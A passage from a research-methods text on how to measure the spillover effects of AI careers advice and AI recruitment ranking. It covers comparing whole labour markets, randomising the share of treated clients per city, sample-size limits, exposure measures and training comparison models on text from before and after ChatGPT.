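If competition is the main concern, researchers can compare whole labour markets instead of regions that share one. In the engineering programme example, they would combine regions A and B and compare the total number of women with that in a similar programme that recruits elsewhere. This removes the double counting but leaves fewer units to compare. If a study merges 200 regions into 40 labour markets, and each market fluctuates as much as each region did, the standard error more than doubles. For national bans and launches, whole countries are suitable units because most people compete for university places and jobs within their own country. However, few countries have had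 such events at times different enough to make the comparison useful.

When the share of people treated varies across markets, as in France and Denmark, researchers can measure the spillover by comparing untreated people in partly treated markets with people in untreated markets. Comparing treated people with people in untreated markets gives the effect of the programme, including the effect of competition.

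This design suits AI tools that one organisation controls, such as a careers app or recruitment software. For example, the recruitment software supplier in the earlier example could first draw lots to decide whether none, half or all of its clients in each city get AI ranking. Researchers could then check whether women screened out by the ranking get interviews at clients without it. The supplier would have to leave some cities without the ranking throughout the study, and the design would also require that applicants rarely look for work outside their own city.

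The main obstacle to this design is sample size. The French experiment's preliminary results covered 9,890 unemployed participants, and the spillover estimate had a standard error of 1.1 points. Detecting a spillover of 0.2 points would require about 240 times as many people, or more than 2 million. The design is therefore more practical for studying AI ranking, which affects every applicant, than for studying advice that few people seek out.

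When markets overlap, researchers can measure how exposed each person is. Altmann and colleagues calculated the share of jobseekers with advice in a person's own municipality and those bordering it. For university applications, a better measure would be the share of a course's other applicants who come from schools with the AI tool, because applicants to the same course may live far apart. Researchers should calculate this share from applications made before the rollout, since the tool may change where people apply.

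The same approach could work for second-hand exposure. Researchers could estimate what share of the adverts in each occupation contain AI text, or ask pupils whether their friends, parents and teachers use chatbots for careers questions. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) samples pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and uses the links between sites to weight pages by likely exposure. Researchers could apply this method to pages about occupations.

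But detectors make mistakes, and people don't always know where advice came from. Even if a lottery decides who gets the tool, exposure may also be related to other things. Pupils in large cities, for example, usually have more contacts at other schools. So researchers should compare pupils who, before the lottery, had the same chance of being highly exposed.

The easiest precaution is to report the change in the total alongside the difference. In the engineering example, the total stayed at 40 women, which would show that the −10 was misleading. But the change in the total is only a before-and-after comparison, so it also includes the effect of any economy-wide shock. It can reveal that women from one region replaced women from another, but not what caused a national decline.

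None of these designs can isolate the effect of training data that every country shares, because they all need the effect to reach some people more than others. Researchers would have to experiment on the models instead. They could train one model on text from before ChatGPT and another on the same amount of text that includes later years, then ask both for career advice. A third model, trained like the second but without the later AI-written pages, would help show whether any change in the advice came from new occupational patterns or from AI text repeating old ones. A randomised trial could then give people different versions of the advice and measure whether their applications change.
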